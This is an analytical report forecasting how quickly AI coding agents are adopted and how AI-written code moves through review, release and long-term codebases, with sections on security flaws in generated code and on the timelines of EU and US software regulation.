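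Programmers were quicker than the public to try AI tools. In Stack Overflow's surveys, 44% of respondents used them in their development work in 2023, and 62% did in 2024, so use passed half of respondents between two and three years after GitHub announced Copilot. Git, which had a similar audience, took about four times as long to reach that point. But the AI figures include occasional users, while Git users normally kept whole projects in it.

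### What the record implies for coding agents

Coding agents have most of the features that helped earlier tools spread. They run on a company's existing computers or on the provider's servers. Companies can pay by the month, so a manager can try an agent with five engineers and cancel if they dislike it. Agents also work in the company's existing languages and repository, so one engineer can start alone, unlike the first user of Git. The spread of FORTRAN is therefore a better guide than that of cloud hosting to how quickly programmers will begin using agents.

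FORTRAN's spread is a limited guide to how quickly companies will come to rely on AI coding agents. A compiler follows fixed rules, so programmers could soon trust its output and stop reading the machine instructions. An agent may misunderstand what someone wants, and it can give different answers to the same request. If an agent writes half of a vendor's new code, someone still has to decide whether that half is right. Sites that adopted FORTRAN had no comparable review burden.

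We can't get a single date from history, partly because it isn't clear when coding agents began. One could count from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models; from June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot; or from February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. The table adds three waiting times, taken from earlier technologies, to each of these dates, using nine and a half years for Git.

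| Starting date | FORTRAN's 19 months | Redwine and Riddle's 7.5 years | Git's 9.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | January 2019 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| Copilot, June 2021 | January 2023 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | September 2026 | August 2032 | August 2034 |

The nine dates run from 2019 to 2034. Counting from Claude Code instead of the transformer makes the result almost eight years later, and using Git's waiting time instead of FORTRAN's has about the same effect. Two of the dates are close to when GitHub's data suggest agents will start half of all pull requests, between mid-November and late December 2026. One implies that agents are spreading as fast as FORTRAN did, and the other that they are spreading about as slowly as Git did. A writer can therefore make the spread of agents look unprecedented or ordinary by choosing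 a different starting date.

The starting date should fit what is being counted and be chosen the same way as in the historical case. For FORTRAN and Git, it is when people could first use the tool, so the fair starting date for pull requests from agents is 2025. Completion tools and research papers don't provide a suitable starting date because neither could open pull requests. Counted from 2025, the spread of agents looks like FORTRAN's, but in a far larger and more varied population.

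The 17-year average counts from the original idea, so the transformer is a fairer starting point. It dates from 2017, which would put the beginning of popularization in 2034. Yet the JetBrains survey suggests that by 2026 agents had already passed both of Redwine and Riddle's later milestones, 40% and 70% of the community. Even Redwine and Riddle's fastest case took 11 years to become ready for popularization. If the count should instead start with research on automatic programming in the 1950s and 1960s, agents were very slow to arrive, but that doesn't help forecast the next few years.

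For individual use, the old averages are already wrong. They may still help predict harder milestones, such as when half of all software vendors will have moved most of their coding to agents. That is closer to deployment in Fichman and Kemerer's sense, and it requires the kind of company-wide change that slowed cloud hosting and object-oriented programming. If vendors take the 7.5 years that Redwine and Riddle found for developed technologies, the date falls between the end of 2028, counting from Copilot, and August 2032, counting from Claude Code. It could be later, because the 7.5 years end when popularization begins. But the engineers at these companies already use agents every week, which was never true of CASE tools, so the earlier end of the range seems more likely.

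## What slows the step from generated code to shipped products

At the invoicing company, an agent can draft the refund fix in minutes, but the change still has to go through review, testing and release. Agents speed up some of these steps much more than others. Most counts of AI-written code stop at the draft or the merge, so a forecast for products on sale has to add time for the remaining steps.

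### Drafting with people involved

Even at Google DeepMind, which has some of the best AI agents in the world, people still take part in most code changes. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the agent over several rounds or rewrite core parts.

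A change counts as autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. If an engineer describes a bug and then sends two short corrections, she has given three rounds, so her change falls into the 88% that were not autonomous, along with changes that a colleague half rewrote. The figure measures how often people take part, not how many hours they spend. People took part this often even though AI produced nine tenths of the changes.

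Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. However, Huxiu reports that in late November the head of Google DeepMind attributed Google's recent gains to earlier models' help in designing and testing new ones. AI research also involves training runs that last months, which a company making invoicing software doesn't need, so DeepMind's experience is only a loose guide to that of ordinary vendors.

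### Review at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish's customers to follow about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events included commits, meetings and updates in Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. With these records, the economists could trace work from the first line of code to the day a company put it into use.

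A firm's output can rise for many reasons, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Chen and Stratton instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted agents at different times:

effect = change at firms that adopted − change at firms still without agents

Suppose one firm's engineers open 100 pull requests a week before they get agents and 140 a week one year later. Over the same year, a similar firm that doesn't have agents yet goes from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is 40 − 15, or 25 pull requests a week. The study combines many such comparisons.

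The method works only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because adoption dates depend on how long a firm takes to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot, which may have little to do with its growth. A firm that approves tools quickly may also be good at fixing its other problems, and some of that progress would then be credited to agents. But this would exaggerate the benefits, so it can't explain why the effect on finished work was so small.

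| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, could be chance | Small, could be chance; more than 12% ruled out |

A task counted as finished once the company had deployed its code. With agents, pull requests rose by 23% and finished tasks by at most 12%, so at most about half of the gain in pull requests became a gain in output, and possibly none did. If tasks had grown larger, the number finished could have understated the gain in output, but Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

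They attribute the shortfall with agents to code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* gives one reason this work is hard, which is that nobody understands the code because nobody wrote it. At the invoicing company, a reviewer puzzled by a colleague's tax calculation can ask her what she meant, but if an agent drafted it, she may know only what she asked for.

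Jellyfish summarised a preliminary, more positive version of the study as showing that code quality did not seem to suffer. That can be true of the code that companies merge even if first drafts need more correction, because reviewers can spend more time catching the extra flaws.

The data end in March 2026, before the summer's surge in agent use. Longer reviews may have become a bigger problem since then, or companies may have changed how they review.

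### How long a change waits for review

NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear, it just changed its address*, a vendor blog post, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros. Where AI adoption was high, the median review time rose by 441%. A review that used to take one day would now take about five and a half, which hardly matters for a forecast measured in months.

A queue that keeps growing would matter more. If the invoicing company's engineers can review 100 changes a week and agents raise the number to 123, the backlog grows by 23 a week. After six months, about 600 changes are waiting and a new one waits six weeks for review. A company would probably act before then, by hiring reviewers, limiting its agents' output or checking less. Faros also found that 31% more pull requests were merging with no human review, so some teams seem to be checking less.

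Companies can also give some of the reviewing to AI. Ng, a Jellyfish engineer, reports in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* that the company's number of pull requests doubled and was still about that high nine months later. But pull requests from engineers who used the tool were 82% smaller than those from engineers who didn't. Twice as many pull requests at 18% of the size would contain 36% as much code. Smaller changes are easier to review, so the gain may be real, but the number of pull requests is a poor measure of it.

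AI-written code can reach customers even when a company's total output stays flat. Suppose the invoicing company releases 100 changes a month, all written by hand, and a year later still releases 100, of which agents drafted 40. The AI-written share of the changes customers receive has gone from zero to 40%. Chen and Stratton's result puts a bound on how much extra software agents produce, but it is much weaker evidence that AI-written code takes long to reach customers.

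### Repairs after the merge

Some merged changes turn out to be faulty. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched popular open-source projects for repairs to agents' pull requests. The candidates were later fixes that merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. An AI model, which they checked against human labels, judged whether each remaining candidate repaired the earlier change.

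Of 4,505 agent pull requests that could be tracked for the full 30 days, 4.5% had a verified repair. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. The 95% confidence interval is 1.10 to 2.39, so the true gap could be slight or quite large. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the repairs, and people opened 27.4%, though a person may often have noticed the fault and told the agent to fix it.

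Half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week. Repair therefore seems to be a minor cause of delay, adding days to about one change in twenty. But the method misses slow repairs and those made in other files. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

### Testing and old code

Automated tests have to keep up with the extra changes too. A Google employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing, build times and human review. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, likewise found that the hard part was now reviewing code and integrating it with the rest of the product.

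CircleCI, whose service builds and tests companies' code, found a similar split, according to figures that NetForemost quotes. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's throughput on the main version of its code fell by 7%. Both can be true because a few very active teams can raise the average without affecting the median, and the 59% apparently includes work on branches that may never reach customers.

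Coding agents also have trouble with old products. In *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026), the Bucharest start-up DesignVerse describes a test on 15 private systems in fields such as aviation, banking and defence, each 15 to 20 years old with more than a million lines of code. Two widely used agents chose the organisation's own components in only 55–59% of tasks. In the rest, they invented components or picked public ones, which engineers had to find and replace.

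DesignVerse's own system scored 92%, but the company sells that system, which is a reason to treat the comparison cautiously. The rival agents could read the full repository but had no custom rules or other company documents. A bank could write such rules in a few weeks and might get much better results. Agents also overlook internal components less often in a new product, which has few of them.

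### Software that needs approval

Aviation regulators check how a company developed its software as well as how the finished program behaves. They generally accept DO-178C, a standard that requires developers to be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

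DO-178C does not forbid AI drafts, but a company that relies on a tool's output without verifying it has to qualify the tool, which means proving it is dependable enough for the job. That would be very hard for an agent that can give different answers to the same request. A manufacturer can avoid having to qualify the agent by verifying its code as thoroughly as a person's, but then it saves only on drafting, which is usually a small part of the cost.

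In the United States, a significant change to a medical device's software can require a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Under the most common procedure, 510(k), the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company's answers. The company also needs time to prepare its evidence. A change that only restores the device to its cleared specification, or only strengthens its security, usually needs no new clearance, so an AI agent's bug fixes could reach hospitals months before its new features.

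Such products are probably a small part of commercial software, so they affect the date of near-complete adoption much more than the date at which AI writes half of new code.

### Release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra coding reaches a release. The researchers matched GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used them. Developers who had adopted completion tools and agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

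These effects are larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Demirer and colleagues followed individual users, while Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignored the tool. Most of Demirer and colleagues' data come from public repositories. But both studies found that the gains shrink as code gets closer to customers.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines material from the previous stage with human effort. With the values they estimated from completion tools, and in its standard form, the formula is

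Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the material that arrives, H is the human effort available and Y is the output. All three equal 1 before AI. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by only 43%. However large X grows, Y never rises by more than 59%, because people cannot process the rest. If we apply the formula five times, once for each stage up to a release, the 228% rise in lines of code from completion tools becomes a 9% rise in releases. The measured rise was 10%, but the two figures are close partly because the researchers chose the formula's values to fit those data.

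The model fits agents less well. With agents, the number of files that developers changed rose to 3.9 times its old level, far above the model's limit for a tool that only writes lines of code. Demirer and colleagues take such results to mean that agents also do some of the work at later stages. The gap between writing and shipping may therefore narrow as agents learn to test, review and release, and a delay measured in early 2026 may already overstate the current one.

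### Finding customers

Subscribers to the invoicing service get the refund fix without buying anything. The seller of a new product has to find buyers, and business customers may require the same security checks, legal approval and pilots that slowed firms' purchases of AI tools.

App stores are receiving more new products now that software is easier to make, though it is no easier to sell. On Apple's App Store, Demirer and colleagues counted 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling, but it recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month.

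Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

The number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. If 14% of the 100,000 apps from April 2026 got ten ratings, that would be 14,000 apps, compared with 8,400 when 21% of 40,000 did. But these would be small successes, since total use stayed flat. The figures also leave out software that companies buy directly from vendors, which is a large part of the commercial market.

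### Evidence that the delay is shrinking

Hobbyists used to spend years on decompilation, which means rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. In the same month, AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office appeared that mostly worked.

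Cloning suits agents unusually well because someone has already decided what the program should do, and the agent can compare its version with the original. The site's administrator also complained of "half-baked, barely-functional" game ports. A business that replaced Office with a clone would have to worry about support, damaged files and copyright. The clones are good evidence that a large program no longer takes years to write, but much weaker evidence that customers will pay for it.

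The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring saleable work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. Many of the projects are unrelated to software, and a freelancer's job ends at delivery, before a company has to fit the work into a product and maintain it. Still, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that agents are getting much better at finishing work, not just drafting it.

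Companies are also paying for AI coding tools beyond pilot projects. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that spending on these tools rose 7.7-fold in a year. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24 billion of the $34 billion. Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, so it has a financial interest in a high estimate. Spending also reflects prices and heavier use by existing customers, and it would rise even if all the additional code were still waiting for review.

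### Could new firms overtake slow incumbents?

Start-ups have no legacy code and can organise their work around agents from the first day. New public projects are already more than twice as likely as old ones to show traces of agents. If incumbents are slow to adopt agents, start-ups could take their customers and so raise the AI-written share of the market.

The effect depends on how much of the market they win. Suppose AI writes 95% of the new code at new firms and 25% at incumbents. If new firms supply 5% of all new commercial code, the overall share is

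0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 25% = 28.5%

This is only 3.5 points above the incumbents' own share. New firms would have to supply about 36% of new code for the overall share to reach 50%. That seems unlikely within two or three years if products are weighted by sales or use, since business customers change suppliers slowly and use of new apps has stayed flat. New firms could pass 36% much sooner in a simple count of products, because they can publish thousands of programs that hardly anyone uses.

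New firms may have more influence as a threat to incumbents than as suppliers. Koebler quotes Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, as hearing from engineers that software as a service is "dying as a business model". That claim is premature, but it gives vendors who believe it a strong reason to adopt agents faster. Incumbents will probably still account for most of the rise in the commercial share, and their pace depends more on how they organise their work than on what agents can do.

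### An estimate of the delay

If AI drafts half of all new commercial code in a given month, the delay is the number of months until AI-written code also makes up half of the new code that paying customers receive. No study has measured this delay, so the table gives estimates.

| Source of delay | Online services | Installed software | Medical and aviation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject more agent changes | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
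| Review and repair | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| Testing, approval and release | 0–1 | 3–6 | 6–24 |
| Purchase or installation | 0–1 | 1–6 | 3–12 |
| Total | 0–5 | 4–15 | 10–41 |

In the earlier example, 60% of agents' changes and 80% of other changes are merged, so the odds that a change came from an agent are a quarter lower for merged changes than for drafts. At the growth rate of GitHub's logistic curve, agents make up that difference in about a month and a half. The evidence on review times and repairs supports the second row, except for the longer waits for medical and aviation software. The two rows below it are based mostly on judgement.

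If online services account for 65% of new commercial code, installed software for 30% and approval-bound products for 5%, the weighted delay is between 2 and 10 months, with a midpoint of about 6. These weights are guesses too. The delay would be longer if review queues kept growing, and shorter if companies let AI do more of the reviewing or stopped reviewing some changes.

A six-month delay is short compared with the years most vendors may need to move the bulk of their coding to agents. It also applies only to new code, and customers will still be running a lot of older code.

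## How AI-written code builds up in software already in use

The invoicing company could switch to agents next January and have them write 80% of its new code from then on. Its customers would at first still be running a program written almost entirely by people. AI's share of that program would take years to pass half, because the company has years of older code and replaces only a little of it each year.

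Older code hardly matters for a rule that covers only new code, such as a duty to record who reviewed each change, because the company starts keeping records on the day the rule applies. If the rule also covers products already on sale, the company has to go back through all the AI-written code it has accumulated, which grows with every year the rule is late. AI's share of the code in use is therefore a better guide than its share of new code to how hard a late rule is to apply.

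### The build-up calculation

At the end of a year, a product's AI-written code is whatever survives from earlier years plus whatever AI has just added. Dividing by the new total gives the share:

share next year = (A × (1 − D/T) + p × N) ÷ (T − D + N)

Here T is all the code at the start of the year, A is the AI-written part of it, D is the amount deleted during the year, N is the amount added, and p is the AI-written share of the additions. The factor 1 − D/T applies the same deletion rate to old code whether AI or people wrote it.

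Suppose the product starts with 100 units of code, all human-written. Each year the company adds 30 units, 24 of them AI-written, and deletes 10. After one year it has 120 units, of which 24, or 20%, are AI-written. In the second year 110 of the 120 units remain, including 22 of the 24 AI-written ones. Another 24 bring the AI-written total to 46 out of 140, or 33%. The last column below repeats the calculation with 90 units added each year instead of 30.

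| End of year | All code | AI-written code | AI-written share | Share if additions triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 24 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 140 | 46 | 33% | 54% |
| 3 | 160 | 67 | 42% | 61% |
| 4 | 180 | 87 | 48% | 65% |
| 5 | 200 | 106 | 53% | 68% |

With 30 units of code added a year, AI-written code passes half of the code in use in the fifth year, although it makes up 80% of new code from the start. If additions triple, it passes half in the second year. Its share can't exceed 80% in either case, because each year's share is an average of the previous year's share and the share of new code.

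The work of checking old code depends on the amount of AI-written code as well as its share of the total. After five years, the company whose additions tripled has 338 units of AI-written code, more than three times as many as the other company, though its share is only 15 percentage points higher.

Whether a tripling is realistic depends on whose code is counted. GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year, but much of that code will never be sold. Among the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents raised the number of lines added by 30%. In the example, that would mean 39 units a year, and AI-written code would make up more than half of the total in the fourth year. Anthropic's reported 45-fold increase per engineer is far larger than a tripling or a 30% rise.

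### How long code survives

A typical line of code lasts for years, even though software changes often. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, tracked code in 89 repositories and found a median lifespan of about 2.4 years per line. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects and found that half of all lines are deleted within 3.0 years. Counting every moved or edited line as deleted would have cut that estimate to 1.3 years.

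The same choice affects any count of AI-written code in use. Programmers usually look up a line's origin with git blame, a command that shows the last commit to change it. If an agent renames one variable in a line that a person wrote in 2019, git blame attributes the whole line to the agent. A count based on git blame would therefore overstate how fast AI-written code builds up, at least if "AI-written" means that an AI wrote the first version.

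A median life of three years implies a loss of about 20% a year, twice the rate in the example's first year. If the company deleted 20% of its old code annually, AI-written code would pass half of the codebase in the fourth year. But Spinellis and colleagues found that young lines are the most likely to be changed or deleted, and that the risk declines with age. In the extreme case where every deletion hits code added the year before, the old human-written code stays untouched and AI-written code doesn't reach half until the seventh year.

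In Gurov's model, a project near the top of the range removes code 12.5 times as fast as one near the bottom. Most deletion happens in bulk, when a team drops a whole file or feature. Commercial vendors may do this less often than open-source projects because their customers pay for those features.

AI-written lines do not seem to disappear much sooner than human-written ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed lines written by AI agents at 1.11 times the rate for lines written by people (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there may be no difference.

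Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines of code to see how far comparisons of how long AI-written and human-written code lasts depend on the method. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the researchers made 22 comparisons across projects. When they counted each line as separate evidence, 15 of these found that Devin's code was modified sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, no more than chance would produce. It therefore looks reasonable to assume that AI-written and human-written code are deleted at the same rate, though nobody has followed agents' code for much more than a year.

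### Flaws in tests of AI models

Any flaws in AI-written code build up along with it. Veracode, which sells security testing, has been measuring them since July 2025 by giving models ordinary programming tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python and C#. The prompts don't mention security, but each task can be solved in a way that introduces one of four well-known flaws. In the first round, 45% of the solutions contained such a flaw.

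A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56%, meaning that 44% had a flaw. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain in the average, to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the best score at 73%. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by only one point in about a year.

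Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, traces nearly all of October's gain to log injection, a flaw that lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Models had passed only 12% of the log injection tests in July. They were already good at avoiding weak encryption (87%) and SQL injection (about 83%), in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it, and neither figure changed much. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%.

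*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports worse results from tests of four models on 200 tasks. The models produced working code 83–95% of the time, but working code that also avoided the security flaw being tested for only 24–36% of the time. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests.

The tasks were chosen to provoke flaws, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code has one. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a search of 7,703 public files credited to AI tools, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. A company's reviewers and scanners would also catch some flaws before release.

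### Flaws in published software

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* searches published security advisories for flaws introduced with AI coding tools. For each flaw, it finds the commit that repaired it and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, an AI model checks whether it caused the flaw. From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the tracker found 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical.

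The monthly count of vulnerabilities attributed to AI-written code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. There was also much more AI-written code, so the rise doesn't mean that the code was getting worse. The total is also small. The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and could trace a repair for about 11,200 of them, of which 78 (0.7%) were attributed to AI-written code.

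The 0.7% figure is weak evidence that AI-written code is safer, even though AI tools had signed about 5% of public commits in March. Many newly published flaws sit in code that is years old, and the tracker misses AI-written code that carries no signature. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number was five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, a program with more than 300 advisories that appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. The laboratory could confirm only about 20 cases because someone had stripped out most traces of AI.

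### Comparison with human-written code

None of these figures has a human baseline. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct security comparisons between AI and people are still narrow. In one of the larger comparisons, Xia and Miller ran automated scanners on every commit in their 182 projects. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The real gap may be wider, because some "human" commits probably contained unmarked AI code.

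Agents' lines also received corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. This finding is less reliable than the scanner results because Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of result depends on how researchers decide which commits are corrective.

The gap is small compared with the growth in volume. If the invoicing company triples its output and its severe flaws per line rise by half, it adds about four and a half times as many severe flaws a year as before. Most of that increase comes from the tripling.

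Careful use of agents can apparently remove the gap. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), Shafique, Miller and Heymann had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, without access to the existing code. They then fuzz tested both versions by feeding them random input. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more instances of getting stuck. However, the researchers used separate stages for design, coding and review, and stress that the results depended on close supervision, and few vibe coders work this way.

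### How old flaws produce new ones

A coding agent reads the surrounding code to match its style, and it can copy that code's flaws too. Suppose an old search function at the invoicing company pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. An engineer asks an agent for a similar search by supplier, the agent follows the existing pattern, and the product now has two functions open to SQL injection.

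Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. On 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results averaged 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also affected. Warning the agents about bugs in existing code reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

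The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate web application next to insecure ones they didn't need to use. Security fell by 3.4 points compared with writing the application on its own, and rose by 4.4 points when the neighbouring applications were secure. A company therefore gets safer code if it cleans up its existing code before handing over to agents, and will have more copies of insecure code to find if it waits.

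Xia and Miller's monthly data are consistent with this. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. If that held as the share rose from 20% to 53%, the range in the first table, the odds would rise by nearly 30%. This is only a correlation, and projects that grow quickly might both use more agents and need more repairs.

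### Why late repair is costly

If a regulator in 2031 ordered vendors to recheck all AI-written code that handles payments, including code in products already on sale, the invoicing company would first have to find that code. In the example's fifth year, it would have to search 106 units if it had kept records of which code was AI-written, and all 200 if it hadn't. The project's history can only partly replace those records, since signatures may be missing and later edits obscure who wrote a line. Even Gurov's purpose-built matching program missed about a quarter of deletions.

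Other programs may also depend on the faulty code. An accounting firm might have built its own software around how the invoicing service rounds tax, and correcting the rounding could break that software. A flaw in a shared library can affect many more programs. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free, human-written Java library used in thousands of products. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding, and that vulnerable copies might stay in use for a decade or longer.

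Then someone has to understand the code well enough to change it safely. The engineer who approved an agent's change in 2027 may have left by 2031, and may never have understood it well. People still do much of this work. They made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's data, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made most changes to agents' code under every counting method the study used. Veracode reports that 82% of organisations already have a backlog of unrepaired security flaws, known as security debt.

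### Could agents make repair cheap?

All of this assumes that repairs will still need scarce engineers. If agents can find flaws, fix them and rewrite whole programs, a rule adopted late might cost much less to apply than we would expect from the size of the backlog.

There is decent evidence that AI agents can catch many of the flaws in their own code. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents asked to review vulnerable code they had just written identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. If a second pass caught and correctly fixed 70% of the flaws in Veracode's October tests, the share of results with a flaw would drop from 38% to about 11%. The two tests cover different flaws, so this is only an illustration. Investors seem to expect something similar. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that shares in JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components,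 fell by nearly 25% on the day Claude Code Security, an AI tool for finding flaws, came out.

Rewriting software may also take less work. Shafique and colleagues changed one of their Linux programs just by editing the instructions they had given the agents, and they argue that new developers could maintain such software with almost no knowledge of the code. If so, it matters less that the original engineer has left. But these Linux programs have unusually good manuals, while the invoicing service's code may be the only full description of what the service does, including how it rounds amounts, which the accounting firm relies on.

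Agents are least helpful with the parts of repair that happen outside the code. They can't recover a record that nobody made or force a hospital to install an update. Even a cheap fix has to be tested, approved and installed, which adds months for some products. Repair costs will probably fall a lot for online services, which the vendor can update itself, and much less for software that customers install or regulators approve.

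AI-written code would also build up faster if rewriting old code became cheap. Suppose the company in the first example has agents replace an extra 20 units of old code each year, on top of its usual changes. AI-written code then passes half of the total in the second year instead of the fifth, even though the product grows no faster. This could make a late rule harder to apply, depending largely on whether the company records what it replaces. Such records are easy to keep at the time but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

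## How long laws, standards and platform rules take to apply

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that requires software vendors to record which of their code is AI-written. Several laws cover such code anyway, because they apply to software regardless of how it was produced. Rule-making time, measured from a rule's formal proposal to the day people must obey it, ranges from one year to more than six years for the laws in the table.

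| Law | Proposed | Applies from | Months | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2022 | September 2026 | 48 | Makers of software and hardware products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, all duties | September 2022 | December 2027 | 63 | The same companies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | December 2026 | 50 | Makers of any product, including software |
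| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | Suppliers of AI models |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (latest date in a 2025 proposal) | 79 | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems |
| US attestation for critical software | May 2021 | June 2024 (withdrawn January 2026) | 37 | Vendors to federal agencies |
| US security rules for medical devices | March 2022 | March 2023 | 12 | Makers of connected medical devices |

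The table leaves out proposals that failed. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the new Product Liability Directive and a separate directive on liability for AI on the same day in September 2022. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the AI directive. Averaging only finished laws therefore gives too optimistic an estimate for a new proposal, which may never apply.

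### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, 27 months after it was proposed. Lawmakers gave companies another three years to prepare for the main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027. That preparation time is more than half of the 63 months between the proposal and the date the main duties apply. For the duty to report attacks, lawmakers allowed only 21 months to prepare.

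In CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, Anthony Rutkowski traces the law to a strategy the EU published in December 2020. Counting from then lengthens the whole process to seven years. Rutkowski considers the law unworkable and wants a simpler successor that uses AI.

The Act binds the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. If the invoicing company sells a desktop program, it is the manufacturer whether its engineers, a contractor or a coding agent wrote the code. It must also take care that the libraries it includes don't weaken the product's security. The Act doesn't cover a hobbyist who generates a library and gives it away without making money from it, so the companies that use the library are responsible.

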